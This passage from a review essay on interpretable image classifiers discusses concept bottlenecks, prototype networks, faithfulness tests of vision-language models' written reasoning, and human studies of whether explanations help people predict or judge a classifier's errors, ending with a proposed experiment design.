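| Skin lesions | Clinicians' | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | Label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
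| Birds | Annotators' | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds | Label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The results on skin lesions and birds go in the same direction as those on the robots. On skin lesions, the label-free model did worst when only some concepts were corrected, and its accuracy fell to 60.0% after two corrections. On birds, it started more than twice as accurate as the model with human concepts but ended far less accurate.

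The bird result comes from a single training run on about 1,400 photographs. Many of the original attribute labels for individual photographs are wrong, so some "corrections" will have introduced errors. But the same labels raised the other model's accuracy by 31 percentage points, so wrong labels alone probably don't explain the 40-point fall. More probably, the label-free scores contained much information that helped identify the species but didn't correspond to the attributes the scores were named after.

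### When a model writes the parts down

Multimodal models can now describe a picture in words before naming what it shows, as in "red breast, thin beak, therefore a robin". The list resembles the middle layer of a chain, but with a side channel, because the picture remains available while the model writes its answer. The label could therefore depend on the list, on the picture or on both.

Editing a model's written reasoning can separate these possibilities. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence at the start of the reasoning and left the picture unchanged. They tested ten models with downloadable weights on 3,000 questions. For each model, they analysed only the questions it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. The questions about everyday photographs concerned colours, materials and states, such as the colour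 of a cap.

The models were still right 94% of the time after a neutral sentence, but only 50% of the time after a false one. In another 46% of cases, they gave the answer the false sentence implied. The best model was still right after a false sentence on 84% of questions, and the worst on 16%. Uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the effect, because the models did no better (47.5%) on questions they had answered with more than 99% confidence. When a written description replaced the photograph, they were still right after a false sentence 86% of the time.

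What a model has written can determine its answer, even when the picture plainly contradicts it. This is evidence that the answer depends on the description, but it also means that an early mistake in the description may go uncorrected. However, "the cap is red" practically states the answer to a question about the cap's colour, so using it is closer to inferring "bird" from "flamingo" than to inferring it from a beak and a wing.

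*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which changes the picture and leaves the text alone. It edits the visual features that a model cites in its explanation. If a model had cited a robin's red breast, for example, the edit might make the breast grey. The model then answers again, and the test checks whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. The researchers report frequent mismatches on general knowledge questions, driving scenes and spatial puzzles. In an earlier version, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), the scores depended more on which language model extracted the features and judged the answers than on which program edited the pictures, so they partly reflect the judge as well as the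 model being tested.

A correct answer also doesn't show that a model described the picture accurately or reasoned about it faithfully. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) documents correct answers after descriptions that don't match the picture, and wrong answers after accurate descriptions. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports no consistent relation between a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its reasoning about pictures.

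None of these tests changes one item in a model's written list of a bird's parts and checks whether the predicted species changes. Such a test would be the written equivalent of editing a concept score. To be informative, it would have to change items that are evidence for the species but don't name it, and include a meaningless list as a control.

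## Whether people understand the model better

A classifier can pass every test described so far and still leave its users no wiser, for example because it displays more scores than anyone can take in. Whether people understand it better is a separate question, which researchers study by giving people tasks. The tasks differ a great deal in what they can show:

| What participants do | What a good result shows |
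|---|---|
| Choose the explanation they prefer, or rate how clear it is | People like the display |
| Name a concept, or find it in a new picture | People can tell what the concept responds to |
| Predict which label the classifier will give | People have learned how the classifier behaves |
| Judge whether the classifier's label is right | People can tell when to rely on the classifier |

The most direct test of whether people understand a classifier is to ask them to predict its labels. The best test cases are the images it gets wrong. A birdwatcher who has never seen an accurate classifier at work can predict most of its labels by naming the birds herself, and her predictions will fail only where the classifier is wrong.

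Her knowledge of birds would also help her judge whether a label is right. Someone else might know that a classifier answers "robin" whenever it detects a red breast, but be unable to tell whether the bird is a robin. Identifying the concept a prototype responds to is a first step towards understanding, because people need to know this before they can predict the prototype's effect. Preferences are the weakest evidence of understanding, because people may like an explanation that misdescribes the classifier.

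### Believing wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran the first studies of how people use ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people on Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. For comparison, they tested Grad-CAM heat maps and BagNet, a network that scores small regions of a picture and adds up the scores for each class.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

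| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

If people could always tell right predictions from wrong ones, the difference would be 100 points. The results show that the explanations failed to expose most of the errors. Kim and colleagues conclude that people tend to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation, but the results don't show that explanations made people more trusting, because the study had no group without them. Such a group would have had nothing to base its judgments on.

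In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the right one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the classifier was right, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM. When the classifier was wrong, success with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%. The researchers did not test the two prototype networks on wrong predictions in this task.

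Participants predicted the classifier's own choice only for Grad-CAM and BagNet. They identified BagNet's choice only 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though BagNet always chooses the class with the strongest heat map and they could see the maps. The maps for the leading classes probably looked too similar. This matters for designers of chains because people may not be able to see which class has the larger sum of evidence, even when the label is an exact sum of visible evidence.

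Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, close to zero. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, though neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The networks' scores evidently measured something different from what people meant by "similar", as Hoffmann and colleagues had argued from their altered pictures.

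*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. It also objects that HIVE separated the prototypes by class and hid their similarity values, so participants couldn't follow the classifier's actual process. This criticism is fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in pilot studies couldn't cope with the full versions. For example, ProtoTree has 511 branching points, and participants made only the last two decisions. They did understand decision trees in simple form, answering 86.5% of questions about one correctly. HIVE therefore didn't test the complete explanations, though few users could have followed them.

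Although the explanations had given them little help, participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 once they learned their scores. They also said they would give up explanations only for a more accurate classifier. On average, they required a gain of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving.

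### More confidence without better judgement

Suppose someone is shown 50 right and 50 wrong predictions and judges which are right. Without explanations, she accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so 60 of her 100 judgements are correct. With explanations, she accepts 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. She now trusts the classifier more, but still makes 60 correct judgements.

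This can happen because most displays contain only evidence for the label the classifier chose. If it mistakes an Elegant Tern for a Caspian Tern, the bird probably looks like a Caspian Tern, so pictures of Caspian Terns will make the mistake look convincing. A list of concepts can have the same effect if the network infers the concepts from the species, because it will then list all the typical attributes of the wrong species. Only someone who checks them against the photograph will notice the mistake.

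In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 lay people to judge whether a system had correctly identified birds from the CUB dataset. One group saw five example photographs from the predicted species. The other saw one photograph from each of the five most probable species.

| Examples shown | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13.3 points |
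| Five most probable species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29.1 points |

The second group was more suspicious of every prediction, but it was also better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. The gap between its suspicion of incorrect predictions and of correct ones was more than twice the first group's. Overall, 64.6% of its judgements were correct, compared with 54.6% of the first group's.

However, the photographs came from equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, whereas the system is right about 88.6% of the time on the full test set. If people accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates there, the first group would judge about 83% of them correctly and the second about 76%. Someone who accepted every prediction would be correct about 89% of the time, so a better explanation doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. But people might reject fewer predictions once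 they learned how rarely the system fails, and in medicine it may be worth questioning many right answers to catch one wrong one.

Neither HIVE nor this experiment included people who saw no explanation. The studies by Bogani and colleagues did include a group that saw only the label, and in those studies, seeing the concepts helped only under certain conditions.

### How many concepts people can use

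*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that explain a trained network using concepts labelled in a separate set of images. These methods often use hundreds or thousands of concepts, but in the paper's human studies, explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful in practice.

The usual CUB bottleneck has 112 concepts, and the label-free bottleneck in Park's shuffling test had 892. A designer could use fewer concepts, but this may make the classifier less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga's independent bottleneck with 22 attributes would be within the limit, but it identified fewer than half of the birds.

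Another option is to keep all the concepts but display only the most important ones, which can mislead people. Suppose five displayed concepts favour "robin" over "thrush" by 2 points in total, and each of the 107 hidden ones favours "thrush" by 0.02. The hidden concepts add up to 2.14, so the classifier outputs "thrush" even though all the displayed concepts favour "robin".

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts are often harder for networks to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, which would shorten the list further.

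### Finding a concept in a new picture

Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ with PIP-Net, a prototype network that shares its prototypes between classes, and with CFM, which names its concepts in words. They showed 120 people example patches for a concept and a new picture with four marked regions. Participants had to choose the region that the model assigned to the concept, or "none of the above". Guessing would succeed at most 25% of the time.

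| Pictures | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| Various objects (PartImageNet) | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| All | 69.1% | 60.1% | 51.5% |

DisParQ was significantly better overall, but not significantly better than PIP-Net on birds. Each participant answered 21 of these questions, covering seven concepts from each method. The concepts came from the four that mattered most to a prediction, so people did best with DisParQ on concepts that the models relied on.

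The same people also rated how consistently each concept showed the same feature, and the ratings didn't always match how often they found the concepts. On birds, they rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but found both about equally often. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, but found DisParQ's concepts 16 percentage points more often than PIP-Net's. Ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about both collections.

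Pardyl and colleagues say the task measures how well people can predict the model's reasoning. It covers only one step of that reasoning, locating a concept. Someone could find the wheel in every picture without knowing whether the model uses it to recognise a jeep.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) produced prototypes with an image generator instead of cutting them from real photographs. Participants asked to pick the set of prototypes that best fitted an ImageNet picture chose correctly 73% of the time with the generated prototypes, compared with 57% and 59% with two earlier methods. They also ranked the three methods by how well each reflected the model's decision process, which they could not observe. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such a ranking can measure only how plausible an explanation seems.

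### What ratings can and can't show

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which every label score is an exact sum of contributions from concepts. Each concept's value is in turn an exact sum of contributions from pixels, so the display can highlight the pixels responsible. The concepts come from the network's own features and are not named in advance.

Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. They preferred the concepts to the individual channels of a similar network. To isolate the effect of highlighting, the study used two versions of each of 200 concepts, with and without highlighted pixels, and no participant saw both. Highlighting raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on average. One concept, an upward curve, gained 2.5 points, presumably because people couldn't guess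 from whole pictures that the network was responding to a curve.

The control group makes this study more convincing than most, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The plotted comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and only about four people rated each version. Some of those low scores will have been due to chance, so a second group would probably have given higher scores even without highlighting.

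The researchers also used the network to analyse a basketball picture that it had labelled "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both labels. A natural next experiment would test whether people who had seen such explanations could predict which other basketball pictures the network would get wrong, which ratings can't show.

Users can also change the concepts themselves. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, let people split prototypes that mixed different features, such as a bird's head and its wing. A participant sorted the example patches into two groups. The program then copied the prototype, trained each copy on one group, and adjusted the weights connecting the copies to the labels. The rest of the network stayed fixed.

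Eighteen people took part for each of three collections:

| Pictures | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% |

The shares in the middle column are high partly because a program selected the ten prototypes most likely to be inconsistent. In a separate test on CUB, where the program also did the splitting, accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On the computer-generated FunnyBirds dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

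The people who rated the new prototypes had just spent six to ten minutes creating them, and may have expected an improvement. A control group could have rated prototypes that the program had split at random. CUB's annotations provide some independent evidence of improvement. After automatic splitting, the share of a prototype's patches that showed its most common body part rose from 84% to 90%, so the prototypes had become more consistent, but the researchers didn't test whether this helped anyone predict a label.

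### Wanting more than one label

A survey by Chang and colleagues gives one argument for classifiers that predict labels at several levels. They showed 100 CUB photographs to each of 50 people with varying knowledge of birds. For each photograph, participants first picked the label that best defined the bird further. They chose its order 29.2% of the time, its family 30.4%, its species 36.4% and none of these 4%. People who knew more about birds tended to choose narrower labels.

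Participants who had not answered "none" then said whether they had felt an "impulse to choose more than one label". Most answers were yes, whichever level the person had picked, and among experts the share was close to 80%. The paper's introduction says that only 36.4% of choices favoured a single label, but that figure is the share of answers to the first question that picked the species.

The survey is good evidence that no single level suits everyone. It is weaker evidence that people want several labels at once, because the word "impulse" makes people more likely to say yes, and participants gave up nothing by saying yes. It provides no evidence about understanding, since participants saw neither a classifier's predictions nor an explanation. It also doesn't favour deriving the broad label from the narrow one, since a fork can display all three levels too.

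### A study that would test the full claim

The full claim is that people understand a classifier better because it computes its label from parts they can see. To test it, researchers could compare a chain, a fork and an ordinary classifier on the same task:

1. They train all three on the same pictures with the same kind of image network. The chain and the fork predict the same concepts, no more than about 30.
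2. They assign each participant at random to one classifier. The chain and the fork have identical displays, with concept scores and a label, while the ordinary classifier shows only its label.
3. Participants study some pictures with the display and the true label.
4. They then see new pictures with the true label but no display, and predict whether the classifier will get each one wrong. If they expect an error, they also name the wrong label.
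5. Participants with a chain or a fork finally see some concept scores and a label, and say what the label would become if a particular score changed.

The true labels in the fourth step remove most of the advantage of knowing about birds. Removing the display prevents participants from reading off the answer. Kim and colleagues describe a similar method by Fel and colleagues, who taught people with explanations and then tested them without any.

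The main score would be the share of errors that a participant predicts, minus the share of correct answers that she wrongly predicts to be errors. Someone who predicts an error every time would score zero. The test should include some pictures that all three classifiers get wrong in the same way. Otherwise, one classifier might seem easier to understand only because its mistakes are more obvious.

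The robots that Skirzyński and colleagues created would suit a first version, since nobody already knows about Glorps and Drents. A second version could use photographs and include experts. Kim and colleagues recommend testing explanations with experts, which could matter a great deal here. A radiologist can check a score for "bone spur" against an x-ray, which most lay participants can't. But she can also ignore the score and grade the x-ray herself, so her predictions of the classifier's errors would show whether she understood it, while the accuracy of her diagnoses wouldn't.

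The study would need more people than most of those above. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

```
n  =  15.7 · (σ / Δ)²
```

participants, where σ is the standard deviation of their scores. In HIVE, it was often around 30 points. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 140 people per group, whereas groups of 50 could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points.

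If people predicted the chain's errors better than those of the other two classifiers, this would support the full claim. If they predicted the chain's and the fork's errors equally well, and both better than the ordinary classifier's, then seeing the parts would have helped, but not because the label depends on them. The final step would show whether the display had misled anyone into expecting an edited score to change the fork's label.
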